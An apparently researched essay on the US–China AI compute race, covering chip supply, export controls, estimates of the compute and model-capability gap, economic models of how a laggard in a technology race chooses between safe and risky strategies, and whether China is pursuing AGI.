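# How a rival might respond to a costly AI compute race: the case of the United States and China

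## The compute race and the gap between the two sides

The AI compute race is the competition between the United States and China for the computing capacity that advanced artificial intelligence requires. Developers in both countries build AI models by running enormous numbers of calculations on specialised chips, and Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the best ones. The United States is adding these chips much faster than China, and since October 2022 it has limited which ones Chinese companies may buy. Even so, the best Chinese models have usually stayed within a year of the best American ones. A country in China's position can respond in several ways, and the choice depends on how far behind it is and in what respect.

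"Compute" is the amount of computation available to train and run AI models. Many Americans see artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across nearly all cognitive work, as the prize in the race. Barath Harithas set out the strategists' reasoning in *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a 2025 paper for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). They believe that the first country to reach AGI will dominate for a century, and that the United States should therefore hold back China's supply of compute while enlarging its own.

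### What compute buys

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, that determine how it turns an input into an output. To set these numbers during training, the developer feeds the model text in small pieces called tokens, has it predict each next token, and after every batch adjusts all the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved the predictions. Inference means running the finished model, for instance to answer questions or write code.

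Inference requires only the weights from training. The Chinese company Z.AI has designed a model with roughly 3 trillion weights, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). At one byte per weight, the file would be about three terabytes, which fits on one ordinary hard drive. Anyone with the file and enough chips could run the model without having paid for the training.

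A rule of thumb puts the cost of training at six arithmetic operations per weight per token:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is the total number of operations, N the number of weights used for each token, and D the number of tokens. The research group Epoch AI lists one of Alibaba's Qwen3 models at 4.8 × 10²⁴ operations, with 22 billion of its 235 billion weights active at a time. The formula implies about 36 trillion tokens of training text. OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations. A single H100, Nvidia's leading chip of 2022, would need about 670 years to perform that many at its full rated speed, so developers spread the work over many chips. Harithas gives a figure of about 25,000 chips for GPT-4 and cites expert estimates that one leading model could take millions of chips by 2030.

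Developers keep paying for larger training runs because the results are fairly predictable. As the number of weights and the amount of training text grow together, a model's prediction error falls roughly as a power law. Each tenfold increase in compute removes about the same fraction of the error that more training could still remove. Progress by this route continues, but each step costs several times as much as the last.

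Besides training the final model, laboratories use compute to run experiments, to let models reason at length before they answer, and to serve customers, and these uses compete. At a Beijing conference in January 2026, Lin Junyang, then technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said that American laboratories put massive resources into next-generation research, while in China daily demand from users already takes up most of the compute, according to eWeek's *Chinese Tech Leaders Temper Expectations in Global AI Race* (2026).

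How good a model is depends on its training methods as well as its compute, and those methods change over time. Epoch AI combines many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-4 scored about 126, while the March 2025 version of DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, scored about 137 with roughly a sixth of the training compute. Researchers therefore use the term "effective compute" for physical compute multiplied by how efficiently the algorithms use it. The side that is behind can raise its effective compute by using more physical compute or by improving its algorithms.

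### What an AI chip consists of

An Nvidia AI "chip" is a package of several pieces of silicon, and a shortage of any one of them holds up the whole package. Epoch AI describes the main parts in a 2026 study of Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips. The logic die, or processor, does the arithmetic. Manufacturers cannot make a single die much larger than about 850 square millimetres, so designers now place two or more side by side. High-bandwidth memory (HBM), made of stacked memory dies, sits next to them. The interposer, usually a slab of silicon with dense copper wiring, lies underneath and carries data between processor and memory over thousands of parallel paths. Nvidia's Blackwell chip joins two large logic dies and eight stacks of HBM in this way. Joining the parts, which engineers call packaging, is itself a difficult manufacturing step.

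Memory matters as much as arithmetic because a model produces its answer one token at a time and must read its weights from memory for each token. Nvidia's B300 holds 288 gigabytes and reads 8,000 gigabytes a second, according to specifications compiled in *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025). Reading the full memory once therefore takes 36 milliseconds, however fast the processor is. In China, high-bandwidth memory (HBM) is the scarcest of these parts in 2026.

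Network speed also matters, because training a leading model takes tens of thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, and a chip sits idle while it waits for data. Nvidia's own links carry up to 900 gigabytes a second per chip, compared with 64 for a common industry standard, and the company connects 72 chips in one rack into a single fast unit. Software determines how much of this capacity a developer can use. Nvidia's programming system, CUDA, had a twelve-year head start on Huawei's equivalent, which developers often describe as unstable and badly documented.

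### The American buildout

Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, the four largest American cloud companies, have announced $650 billion in AI spending for 2026, according to the Brookings commentary *China is running multiple AI races*. The commentary also cites a projection that total American spending on AI computing infrastructure will pass $2.8 trillion by 2029.

Stanford University's annual AI Index compares the two countries by private investment in AI. The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) gives the totals as $285.9 billion for the United States and $12.4 billion for China, a ratio of 23 to 1. That ratio probably overstates the difference in resources because it excludes state money, and the Chinese government supports its chip industry heavily. It also doesn't show how many chips each side can get for its money, which depends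 on prices, factories and what the law lets each side buy.

### Measuring the compute gap

The compute gap is the ratio of one side's available compute to the other's. Published values range from about 3:1 to 100:1, mostly because analysts count different things.

The low figure comes from CSIS. Harithas projected that by the end of 2025 the United States would have 14.3 million AI chips installed and China 4.6 million. These totals include all chips bought over several years and still in use, with strong and weak chips counted equally. Of the Chinese total, 2.69 million were chips that Nvidia had deliberately weakened so that it could sell them legally in China. Harithas notes that this makes the gap in computing power wider than threefold.

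Epoch AI instead measures how much computing power Nvidia and Huawei each produce in a year. To add up different chips, it converts them into H100-equivalents by dividing each chip's total processing power (operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation) by that of an H100. For 2026, Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce 5.9 million chips, worth 23 million H100-equivalents, and Huawei to produce 1.5 million, worth 880,000. Huawei would make about a quarter as many chips, each with about a seventh of the power on paper, giving Nvidia a lead of roughly 25 to 1 in total computing power. At the end of Epoch AI's uncertainty range most favourable to Huawei, its output is 6% of Nvidia's, a ratio of about 17 to 1.

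| Source | What it compares | US side | Chinese side | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSIS | Chips installed, end of 2025 (projection) | 14.3 million | 4.6 million | 3 to 1 |
| Epoch AI | Chips made in 2026, Nvidia and Huawei | 5.9 million | 1.5 million | 4 to 1 |
| Epoch AI | H100-equivalents made in 2026, Nvidia and Huawei | 23 million | 0.88 million | about 25 to 1 |
| CSIS | Exaflops: five US laboratories at the end of 2024, and the 2025 target of China's state computing network | 8,840 | 300 | about 30 to 1 |
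| eWeek | Compute of leading laboratories, as Lin judged it | not given | not given | 10 to 1 up to 100 to 1 |

Harithas's second comparison is in exaflops (billions of billions of operations a second), and its result depends heavily on how those operations are counted. He credits each H100 with 4 petaflops, or 4 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, while Blablová and Rahman list the same chip at just under 1. Both figures are legitimate, but the lower one is for calculations with 16-bit numbers. Using 8-bit numbers doubles the speed, and a hardware shortcut that skips zeros doubles it again. A ratio means little unless both sides are measured the same way, and it is not clear that China's target uses the same measure as Harithas's H100 figure.

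Nvidia and Huawei are also imperfect stand-ins for the two countries. Nvidia sells worldwide, and the 25 to 1 ratio counts its sales to China on the American side. Epoch AI's ratio leaves out the chips that Google and Amazon design, which the CSIS stock includes. It also leaves out Chinese designers other than Huawei.

The CSIS figure for China excludes two more channels that are hard to measure: smuggled chips and the use of chips in foreign data centres, which Chinese companies have rented on a large scale. Smuggling alone could matter. *The China syndrome threatens America's AI lead even with chip controls* (2026), a commentary on the website ChinaTechNews, puts the value of restricted Nvidia chips now in Chinese hands at $10 billion. At $40,000 each, roughly what Epoch AI assumes for a B300, that would be 250,000 chips, many of them more powerful than any Huawei makes.

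The CSIS estimate also contains errors that make the Chinese stock look too large. It includes 1.9 million Huawei chips for 2024 and 2025 together, but Blablová and Rahman cite reports of 200,000 for 2024 and Epoch AI estimates 800,000 for 2025, or about one million in total. CSIS also counts 1.9 million weakened Nvidia chips, assuming that planned deliveries would go ahead, but in April 2025 Washington stopped them for several months. The legal Chinese stock at the end of 2025 was therefore probably smaller than 4.6 million.

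The ratio of installed American to Chinese compute, measured in H100-equivalents, is very likely well above 3 to 1. It is likely below 25 to 1, because China's stock contains so many Nvidia chips. Whether the gap widens or narrows depends on chip supply. A fast-growing stock soon consists mostly of recent chips, so if China had to rely on domestic chips, the installed ratio would drift towards the ratio of compute added each year.

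National totals may be the wrong quantity to compare. Harithas argues that China needs only enough concentrated compute for one laboratory to keep up. The largest American training cluster in the paper had about 100,000 chips, or about 2% of Harithas's count of the Chinese stock. On that view, China could match American training runs for now, but not once a single run required millions of chips. Blablová and Rahman give the total less weight because dozens of Chinese developers share the country's domestic chips and use many of them for inference. Lin's estimate of ten to a hundred times is rough, but it is the only one in the table that describes the compute available to a working laboratory.

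### Export controls, 2022 to 2026

Export controls are US and allied rules on the sale of chips, chipmaking machines and computing services to China. They have changed often and have sometimes been loosened.

- **October 2022.** The US Commerce Department barred sales to China of chips above set limits on processing speed and chip-to-chip bandwidth, including Nvidia's A100 and H100, and of equipment for making advanced chips. The most precise lithography machines, which print chip patterns with extreme ultraviolet light (EUV), were already off limits. Nvidia answered with the A800 and H800, versions with slower links.
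- **October 2023.** New limits caught those two chips as well, after Chinese companies had bought about 790,000 of them by CSIS's count. Nvidia then designed the much weaker H20.
- **December 2024.** The department extended the controls to HBM.
- **April to July 2025.** Washington imposed a licence requirement on the H20, which froze Chinese orders. In July, after lobbying by its chief executive, Jensen Huang, Nvidia announced that the government would grant the licences.
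- **Late 2025.** Washington approved sales of the H200, a far stronger chip. This time the obstacle was Beijing, which limited imports in order to protect demand for domestic chips.
- **November 2026.** A rule in force since the 19th requires licences for Chinese companies that use large clusters of advanced American chips in other countries.

Anyone who projects China's stock of chips a few years ahead is therefore also forecasting politics in two capitals.

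### How far Chinese models trail

Every model at the frontier of the Epoch Capabilities Index since 2023 has come from the United States. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models took four to fourteen months to match an American model's score over that period, with an average of seven months. For example, OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, scored 146.8, and DeepSeek-V3.2, released that December, scored 144.6. The scores have error margins of several points, so the average lag is more reliable than a comparison of any two models.

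Other measures show conflicting trends. The AI Index of April 2026 put the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7%, down from between 17.5 and 31.6 percentage points, depending on the test, in May 2023. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the Chinese state-owned newspaper China Daily, put the gap at about 3% and called it the lowest on record. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* reported on a US government benchmark that showed the gap widening, although DeepSeek's V4 model was cheaper to run than a comparable OpenAI model in five of seven tests. Percentage gaps in test scores are a poor measure of how far apart models are, because two models that both answer nearly every question correctly will have similar scores even if one is much better at harder work.

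Epoch AI has a more recent figure for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Since January 2026, the best of them have trailed the best closed models by four months on average. Most leading Chinese models are open-weight, so the figure is some evidence of China's position, but the category also includes American models. All these comparisons omit unreleased models. Tang Jie, chief scientist of Z.AI, pointed out at the Beijing conference that American companies have many of them, and that the real gap may be widening as a result.

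A lag of seven months looks short beside a compute gap of 25 to 1, or even 3 to 1. Rapid growth in compute and algorithmic efficiency is part of the explanation. Suppose, using round numbers for illustration, that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result to a third each year, and that the laggard's own compute triples each year. Its compute relative to what it needs for any fixed target then grows ninefold a year. If it has 1/R of the leader's compute, it reaches the target ln R / ln 9 years after the leader, which is six months for a ratio of 3 to 1 and about eighteen for 25 to 1. Because the lag depends on the logarithm of the ratio, even a very large change in the compute gap moves the lag by months, not decades. Still, seven months would be hard to sustain if China's compute really fell to a twenty-fifth of America's and nothing else made up the difference.

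Chinese developers have also made up part of the difference through distillation, which here means training their models on the outputs of American ones. In November 2026 several outlets reported that American companies were getting better at blocking the practice, just as the new rule on foreign data centres took effect. The Business Times, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that Z.AI's 3-trillion-parameter model had missed its planned November release. It also reported that Moonshot AI, another leading developer, expected to release major models every year or more, rather than every six months, if it lost all access to overseas compute.

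The most widely repeated number from these reports is nine months. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, put it in the headline as an upper limit. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) attributes it to an internal estimate by researchers at DeepSeek, who put their lag at three to six months and said it could grow to nine if they lost access to distillation completely. The number is therefore one company's forecast for a situation that has not yet occurred. A nine-month lag would also not be a break with the past, since Epoch AI has already recorded lags of four to fourteen months.

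### The responses open to the laggard

In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, LessWrong forum contributors tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) divide China's capabilities into a homegrown part, which rests on domestic compute, talent and data, and a part derived from the United States through smuggled chips, distillation and espionage. The division is useful because the United States can, at least in principle, cut off the second part but has much less control over the first.

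The laggard can respond in several ways. It can try to match the leader by paying for large clusters of domestic chips despite their cost. It can buy, rent or smuggle the leader's chips. It can redesign its hardware to avoid the manufacturing steps that export controls block, or use algorithms that get the same result with less computation. It can train its own models on the outputs of the leader's models to copy what they have learned. Or it can steal the weights of a model that it could not have afforded to train.

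## Why a side that is behind might change its method

Buying, renting or building more compute keeps the laggard on the leader's path. Different chips and different algorithms take it off that path. The usual argument for leaving has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The prize goes mainly to whoever finishes first.
2. The laggard cannot match the leader on the leader's path.
3. Another path has some chance of success.
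4. Therefore the laggard should shift its effort to the other path.

A football team that is one goal down in the last minute sends its goalkeeper forward, because losing by two goals is no worse than losing by one. Economists have studied when the same reasoning applies to research races, and it applies in fewer cases than this example suggests.

### The argument applied to China

In a paper for CSIS, Barath Harithas sets out this argument in full as it applies to China. He reasons from the position of a Chinese planner who is short of inputs and cannot count on breakthroughs, and describes a counterstrategy with four elements.

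The planner first reorganises the bureaucracy. In 2018 China's Ministry of Science and Technology took over work from 15 other state bodies and was overwhelmed by the administration. In 2023 Beijing moved much of that work elsewhere and set up a Communist Party commission to direct science policy. Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang leads both the commission and the group that approves mergers and directs research money in semiconductors. The planner then centralises compute, so that at least one laboratory has a cluster of at least 100,000 chips. The state computing network, which is meant to have 60% of its capacity in national hubs, is part of this effort.

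Third, China could conceal its strengths as well as its weaknesses, such as how many of its chips come out of the factory defective. The power use of a large computing cluster would not stand out at an aluminium smelter or near a hydroelectric dam. Harithas thinks the United States might learn of a major advance one to two years late, though he gives no example of a hidden cluster. Finally, to bypass the leader's line of development, China would invest in chips modelled on the brain, materials such as graphene, training spread over several data centres, and algorithms that need less compute.

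Only the last of these is a change of method. Centralising compute means following the American method with concentrated resources. Harithas reconciles the two by arguing that concentration serves China for now, but that China will need a different method by the time a single training run takes millions of chips.

### When a laggard gives up

An early result in the theory of races is that the side that is behind quits. Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues (1983), in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, modelled two firms competing for one patent. A firm's chance of making the discovery at any moment depends on its accumulated experience. Both firms gain experience at the same rate, but one starts slightly earlier. A firm working alone would expect a profit, but if both carried on until the discovery, both would expect a loss.

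Under these assumptions, the firm that starts later drops out at once, however small the other's head start, even though it could still get lucky and win. If both carried on, the leader would be the first to gain enough experience that staying in is profitable even against a rival, and from then on it would never leave. The follower can foresee that it would eventually have to quit, so it saves money by quitting now.

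Two changes to the model keep the follower in the race. The first divides the research into two stages, so that a lucky follower can finish the first stage early and become the leader. The second lets each firm see its rival's work only after a delay. In that version, a firm can advance one step in each period, or two steps at more than double the cost. A follower one step behind sometimes takes two steps, because the leader cannot respond until the next period. A follower two or more steps behind gives up. With a shorter delay, the follower gives up at a smaller gap.

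The delay gives the side that is behind a formal reason to conceal what it is doing, since the leader will respond later if it finds out later. Chinese practice fits this poorly, because China's laboratories publish the weights of most of their best models.

In theory, states seem to follow a milder version of the same pattern. Koubi (1998), in *Interstate Military Technological Races and Arms Control Agreements*, modelled countries developing a new weapon. In the model, the leader outspends the laggard, but both spend more as the laggard catches up, and they spend most when they are level. A large gap should therefore reduce the laggard's total effort as well as redirect it.

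Outright quitting is a poor prediction for China, though. It assumes that both competitors lose money if neither quits, which is plausible when a patent gives nearly all the profit to one of them. If an American company built an advanced AI system first, no patent would stop China from using one too.

### When a laggard gambles

A laggard that can choose between kinds of research can also choose a riskier one. Suppose the leader stands still, 2 units ahead, and the laggard has time for one project. A safe project adds a normally distributed gain with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The laggard overtakes only if the gain exceeds 2, which has a probability of 2.3%. A risky project has a lower mean, −0.5, but a standard deviation of 3. Its gain must exceed its mean by 2.5, or 0.83 standard deviations, so the laggard overtakes with a probability of about 20%.

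To close a gap of g, the safe project's result must be g standard deviations above its mean, while the risky project's must be (g + 0.5)/3 standard deviations above its own. The risky project has the better chance when (g + 0.5)/3 is less than g, which is true when g exceeds 0.25.

| Gap | Safe project overtakes | Risky project overtakes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 43% |
| 0.25 | 40% | 40% |
| 1 | 16% | 31% |
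| 2 | 2.3% | 20% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 12% |

If the leader gains another unit in the meantime, a laggard that began 2 units behind faces the odds in the bottom row. Its odds are worse with either project, but the case for the gamble is stronger.

Economists have derived this behaviour in races with many moves. Cabral (2003), in *R&D Competition when firms Choose Variance*, gave sufficient conditions for the leader to choose a safe technology and the laggard a risky one in a race without a fixed end. Anderson and Cabral (2007), in *Go for broke or play it safe?*, isolated the role of risk by letting the players' choices change the variance of the gap between them but not its average movement. In their model, patient players play safe when they are far enough ahead and take risks when they are far enough behind. The 2004 working paper, Cabral and Anderson's *Go For Broke or Play it Safe?*, states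 the important assumption that the payoff from a player's position is bounded, so a player near the bottom has little left to lose.

A side that is behind may gamble for a while and then quit. *Hail Mary Pass* (Liu 2023) models a contest in which each side pays a running cost to stay in, only the side in front can win, and the end comes at a random moment. The follower always takes the risky move, however poor its average return, until the gap reaches a certain size, and then drops out. The safe move doesn't help it, because the gap would never close if both sides advanced at the same steady rate. The gap at which the follower quits grows without limit as the prize becomes more valuable relative to the running cost. If AGI really brought a century of dominance, a follower would keep gambling at almost any gap.

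A laggard's choice of a long shot is therefore weak evidence that the long shot is any good. Liu finds that the leader also takes the risky move, in order to finish the contest, when that move is somewhat better on average than the safe one and the follower is close to dropping out.

Whether people behave like this is less clear. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired participants in a game with a safe option and an unsafe one. The safe option advanced a player one step. The unsafe option advanced them 1.5 steps and paid more immediately, but raised their risk of a setback. After rounds in which both players had chosen safely, each step of lead reduced the odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter. This exploratory result was only just significant (p = 0.048), and it lost significance when the researchers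 excluded players' first-round choices. The data supported neither of their preregistered hypotheses. The unsafe option was also always faster, so choosing it was not much like betting on an unproven technology.

Shrader (2020), however, reports three experiments in which master's students in a business and technology programme chose which hypothetical research projects to fund. Most chose low-risk projects even though the payments favoured high-risk ones. The students were not in a race, so this does not contradict the theory, but it does suggest that a government that wants high-risk projects may have trouble getting cautious managers to pick them.

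### What second place is worth

In the table above, only winning counts. Suppose instead that winning is worth 100 and that the laggard gets 50 for finishing within 4 units of the leader, but nothing if it finishes further back. It starts 2 units behind, so it still gets the 50 as long as it falls no more than 2 units further behind.

The safe project almost never wins, but it comes second about 95% of the time and is worth 50 on average. The risky project wins 20% of the time and comes second 49% of the time, for an average of about 45. The safe project is now the better choice, as it is whenever the second prize is worth more than about 39.

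This result depends on the distance limit. If the laggard received 50 however far behind it finished, it would lose nothing extra when a gamble failed, and the risky project would again be better, by 60 to 51. Liu extends the contest to include an unconditional prize for the loser, and the laggard still gambles. A valuable second place therefore makes the laggard cautious only if a failed gamble would forfeit it.

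China is behind, but it still has a position to lose. Its laboratories have models that trail the American frontier by months and that companies and agencies can use now. If the laboratories moved most of their chips to an unproven method and it failed, they would lose some of that position. Harithas himself compares AI to nuclear deterrence, where the weaker side does not need parity. If near-parity is enough for China, then the benefits do not go mainly to whoever is first, and the case for a desperate gamble is much weaker than talk of a hundred-year dynasty implies.

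Theorists use the term "decisiveness" for how much a small lead matters in a race. *Military Technology Races* (Koubi, 1999) gives the American missile defence programme of the 1980s as a potentially decisive case, since success might have devalued the Soviet nuclear arsenal. In the model in *Uncertainty Information and Risk in International Technology Races* (Trager, 2024), more decisive races are usually more dangerous. States in the model that learn they are far apart compete less, while those that learn they are close cut safety drastically to win.

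Nobody knows how decisive the AI race is. Recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI, could make it very decisive if the leader's models speed up its research so much that a lead of a few months keeps growing. China's average lag of seven months since 2023 is evidence that this had not happened over that period, but it is weak evidence about what comes next. China's choice also depends on whether its leaders want AGI at all.

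### Price pressure and denial

The laggard may be unable to match the leader for two reasons that people often confuse. It may face price pressure, where the inputs are for sale but it cannot afford enough of them, or denial, where it has the money but no one is allowed to sell it the inputs.

*Two Ways to the Top* (Andrews, 2016) models price pressure. Two firms compete to make the better product, and each can use a standard method or one that Andrews calls "crazy". The standard method costs the follower more per unit of effort the further it falls behind, because it must first acquire the leader's knowledge and equipment. The crazy method succeeds less often, but its cost does not depend on the gap. The follower switches to the crazy method once the gap passes a certain size, and stays with it until it succeeds.

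With a fixed budget, and ignoring diminishing returns, a method with a quarter of the standard method's success rate offers a better chance of success once the standard method costs more than four times as much per unit of effort. The follower then switches to save money, even if it has no special reason to want risk. In the model, a cheaper crazy method also makes both firms try less hard when they are close, because a large gap becomes less harmful to the follower and less profitable for the leader.

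If a country that is behind is denied the leader's chips, an alternative to them only has to be better than the next best use of the money. The country may sensibly buy a domestic chip that would be a bad purchase in an open market. The two pressures should therefore lead to different behaviour for most of the responses open to China.

| Response | Under price pressure | Under denial |
|---|---|---|
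| Clusters of domestic chips | Only if they are cheaper than imports | Yes, even at a higher cost |
| The leader's chips | Fewer or older ones, bought openly | Smuggling, and renting abroad |
| Different chips | Designs that cost less | Designs that avoid blocked parts and machines, even if they cost more |
| Cheaper algorithms | Yes | Yes |
| Training on the leader's outputs | Yes, to save on research and training | Yes, to save scarce chips |
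| Stealing model weights | Attractive, since chips to run the model are for sale | Less useful if the thief lacks chips to run the model |

Work on algorithms that need less compute could result from either a shortage of money or denied access to hardware, so it doesn't help tell the two apart. Chinese buyers' willingness to pay extra or take legal risks to get hardware is more informative. They have smuggled hardware and rented foreign data centres on a large scale, and they bought the A800 and H800 in bulk while Nvidia could still sell them. Companies that had run out of money would not do this, so denial better describes China's position on advanced chips, high-bandwidth memory and the machines that make them.

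But Beijing is responsible for part of the denial. It limited imports of the H200, which a government that wanted only to close the gap quickly would not have done. Price pressure would also remain if the controls went away, because American companies would still be spending far more on AI.

Both pressures make the American path slower to follow, but not impossible. Harithas expects the next clusters in the United States to have 300,000 to a million chips, and he thinks China could assemble clusters that large too. By the simple calculation in the previous section, a 25 to 1 disadvantage in compute amounts to a delay of about eighteen months. Saying that a side cannot match its rival therefore usually means that it cannot do so in time, and whether eighteen months is too late depends again on what second place is worth.

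### How good the other path has to be

Almost any research programme has some chance of success, so the side that is behind has reason to change its method only if the new one gives it better odds than its current one.

Taking a different path from the leader's can give a laggard a chance to catch up, even if that path is worse. Cabral (2000), in *Increasing Dominance With No Efficiency Effect*, assumed that two players on the same path succeed or fail together, while players on different paths succeed or fail independently. Suppose the better path yields a step forward 50% of the time and the other 45%. If both players take the better path, the gap never changes. If the laggard takes the other one, it has a 22.5% chance of gaining a step on the leader and a 27.5% chance of losing one. It falls further behind on average, but it could catch up. In equilibrium, a laggard that is far behind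 tends to choose the less promising path, and the gap tends to grow.

This holds only if the two paths are nearly as good as each other. When one is much better, both players take it. If training large models on Nvidia-style chips is much better than every alternative, the theory predicts that China will keep doing it with whatever chips it can get. Cabral also warns that the result may not carry over to races with more than two players, and each country has several leading laboratories.

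The leader wants to use the same method as the side that is behind. In a two-boat sailing race, the crew in front copies the moves of the crew behind so that any change in the wind affects both. American companies can likewise copy a more efficient algorithm once they know how it works, which raises effective compute on both sides and leaves the ratio between them unchanged. A chip design that avoids EUV lithography is harder to neutralise, but mainly because a leader that can buy EUV machines has little need to copy it.

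Outsiders' judgements about which path will win are also unreliable. Harithas recalls that in the 1980s engineers thought optical lithography was near its limit, and that IBM and Bell Labs invested heavily in X-rays as a replacement. Optical lithography kept improving, and X-rays did not replace it. Harithas takes the episode as a warning against assuming that today's path will last, but it is at least as good a reason not to bet against an established technology.

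### Shifting effort or spreading it

Even if all three premises hold, it does not quite follow that the side that is behind should shift its effort. It could instead spread its effort over the established path and several others. *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios* (1987) treats research projects like investments, where the correlation between them matters as well as their individual prospects.

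Suppose that China fully funds five alternative paths, each with an independent 10% chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is 41%. If a shared obstacle determines whether all five succeed or fail together, the chance is only 10%. Five chip designs that all need scarce high-bandwidth memory would therefore be a poor way to spread risk.

Five full programmes also cost five times as much as one. If China instead splits one budget five ways, and each path's chance of success falls in proportion, from 10% to 2%, the combined chance is just under 10%, no better than that of a single full programme. Splitting a fixed budget helps when small programmes achieve more than their share of the budget would suggest, as early research often does. It fails when nothing works below a minimum size, as is usual with a chip factory or a large training run.

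A country that is behind can also begin with small trials of a new method. *Do Stronger Patents Lead to Faster Innovation?* (Das and Klein, 2020) models a race in which two firms choose continuously between a traditional method and an innovative one of uncertain quality. A country with the same choice can pay for a modest test before committing itself, and move more resources to the new method if the results are good.

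Harithas's counterstrategy is an example of spreading, because China would build large conventional clusters while also looking for alternatives to them. Outsiders could distinguish this from shifting by looking at China's spending. Under shifting, spending on conventional chips and clusters would fall as spending on alternatives rose, whereas under spreading both could rise. The state has enough money to fund several approaches at once, even if each is unlikely to succeed. A single laboratory has less freedom, because most of its chips are already serving customers, and an algorithm that works in a small experiment still needs an expensive test at full scale.

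## Whether China is racing for AGI

The strategists in Harithas's account assume that Beijing wants to reach AGI first. China's plans and budgets only partly support this. A country in China's position could try to win, to stay a few months behind the leader, or to spread useful AI through its economy, and each aim would lead it to spend differently.

| Aim | Spending to expect | Research to expect |
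|---|---|---|
| Reaching AGI first | A few very large training clusters, paid for long before they earn anything | Expensive original experiments, with the results kept secret |
| Staying close behind | Enough compute to repeat the leader's results some months later | Cheaper ways to reproduce what already works |
| Spreading useful AI | Many data centres for inference, and subsidies for users | Small, cheap models and tools for particular industries |

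The aims of building AGI and spreading AI through the economy overlap. A government that wants AI in every factory still needs good models, so it has to stay fairly close to the frontier. Efficient models are weak evidence of motive, because a country short of chips would want them whatever its aim. Very large training clusters and secrecy would be stronger evidence of a race for AGI.

### The dispute among analysts

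Brookings describes Chinese companies as racing to make AI more efficient, get it adopted and build it into phones, cars and robots. It says few of them talk about AGI as a turning point in history, with the exceptions of Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, and Eddie Wu, the chief executive of Alibaba. It attributes this pattern partly to government policy and partly to a shortage of chips and money. The shortage makes it hard to tell whether the companies want to reach AGI first, because companies that could not get enough chips would behave much the same even if they did.

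Hannas and Chang of CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, disagree with part of this account. They were replying to articles by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and retired American general Jack Shanahan, who had praised China for applying AI while the United States fixated on AGI. Hannas and Chang accept that China is ahead in applying AI, but argue that the Chinese state has never played down its pursuit of AGI. The state backs several routes to it, including large language models, AI modelled on the brain, and "embodied" AI, which learns by acting in the physical world. Many leading Chinese scientists consider the embodied route the most promising, so a robotics programme can serve both factories and AGI research.

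Hannas and Chang write that these scientists see no contradiction between practical AI and AGI. That is plausible for research ideas but not for chips. As Lin Junyang complained, serving customers and developing new models compete for the same chips.

In *A Comparative Study of the Divergent Paths to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), Lu Chuanying of the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies contrasts an American "model-centric path", which concentrates resources on better models, with a Chinese "general-purpose infrastructure path", which treats AGI as a capability to build into the whole economy. Lu thinks the American path brings faster breakthroughs but could leave the country stuck with one technology, while the Chinese path spreads the risk but is harder to coordinate and makes the timing of breakthroughs unpredictable. The Chinese path resembles the "spreading" strategy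 in the previous section, although Lu presents it as a preference and doesn't mention a chip shortage.

### Official plans and speeches

The State Council, China's cabinet, published its AI Plus plan in August 2025. According to *National Orchestration and Provincial Competition* in American Affairs, the plan calls for integrating AI into six key areas, with targets of 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. *Inside China's mind on AI* (VandeHei, 2026) describes the 2030 target as 90% of the economy, which is broader than the six areas. The plan mentions neither competition nor the United States. A related manufacturing plan from January 2026 aims for three to five general-purpose industrial models, 1,000 industrial AI agents and 500 demonstration projects by 2027.

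China has domestic reasons to want this. VandeHei points out that China's population has shrunk for four years in a row, which makes robots attractive, and that domestic demand is weak.

China's 15th Five-Year Plan, which the National People's Congress approved in March 2026, mentions AGI. It refers to AI 52 times, about five times as often as the previous plan. Qian's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* translates one passage as encouraging work to "explore pathways toward the development of Artificial General Intelligence". Yet Lu wrote three months later that China's strategy documents do not explicitly use the concept.

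The disagreement may come from the Chinese term *tongyong rengong zhineng*, which can mean either "general-purpose AI" or "AGI". Qian, a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab, accepts that "general-purpose AI" was a safe reading in 2017. But the 2026 plan lists general-purpose large models separately, which makes "AGI" the more natural reading. Still, the plan's instruction to "explore" AGI is weak compared with the numerical targets of AI Plus, and its executive summary does not mention AGI. Qian calls Beijing "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled", meaning that it is interested in AGI but has not organised its policy around it.

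Some of that interest comes from scientists. In April 2025 Zheng Nanning, a professor at Xi'an Jiaotong University, briefed the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership, at a session chaired by Xi Jinping. Zheng conceives of AGI as a machine that can perceive, act in and adapt to the physical and social world. Qian also finds that state-backed laboratories justify AGI research in the language of AI Plus. Money labelled as support for adoption may therefore pay for some AGI research, which makes official budgets a less reliable guide to AGI spending.

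Xi gave the main speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026. In DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of specialists' responses, Rebecca Arcesati emphasises his vision of people working with machines that stay under human control, and notes his first known warning about "loss of control" over AI. Kendra Schaefer points to his renewed support for open-source models, which could make other countries dependent on Chinese technology. A government that expected whoever built AGI first to win the contest would have good reason to stop its companies from giving away their best models. But Arcesati mentions reports that Beijing may restrict foreign access to some of them, and a broad restriction would be evidence that its aim had changed.

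### What the state pays for

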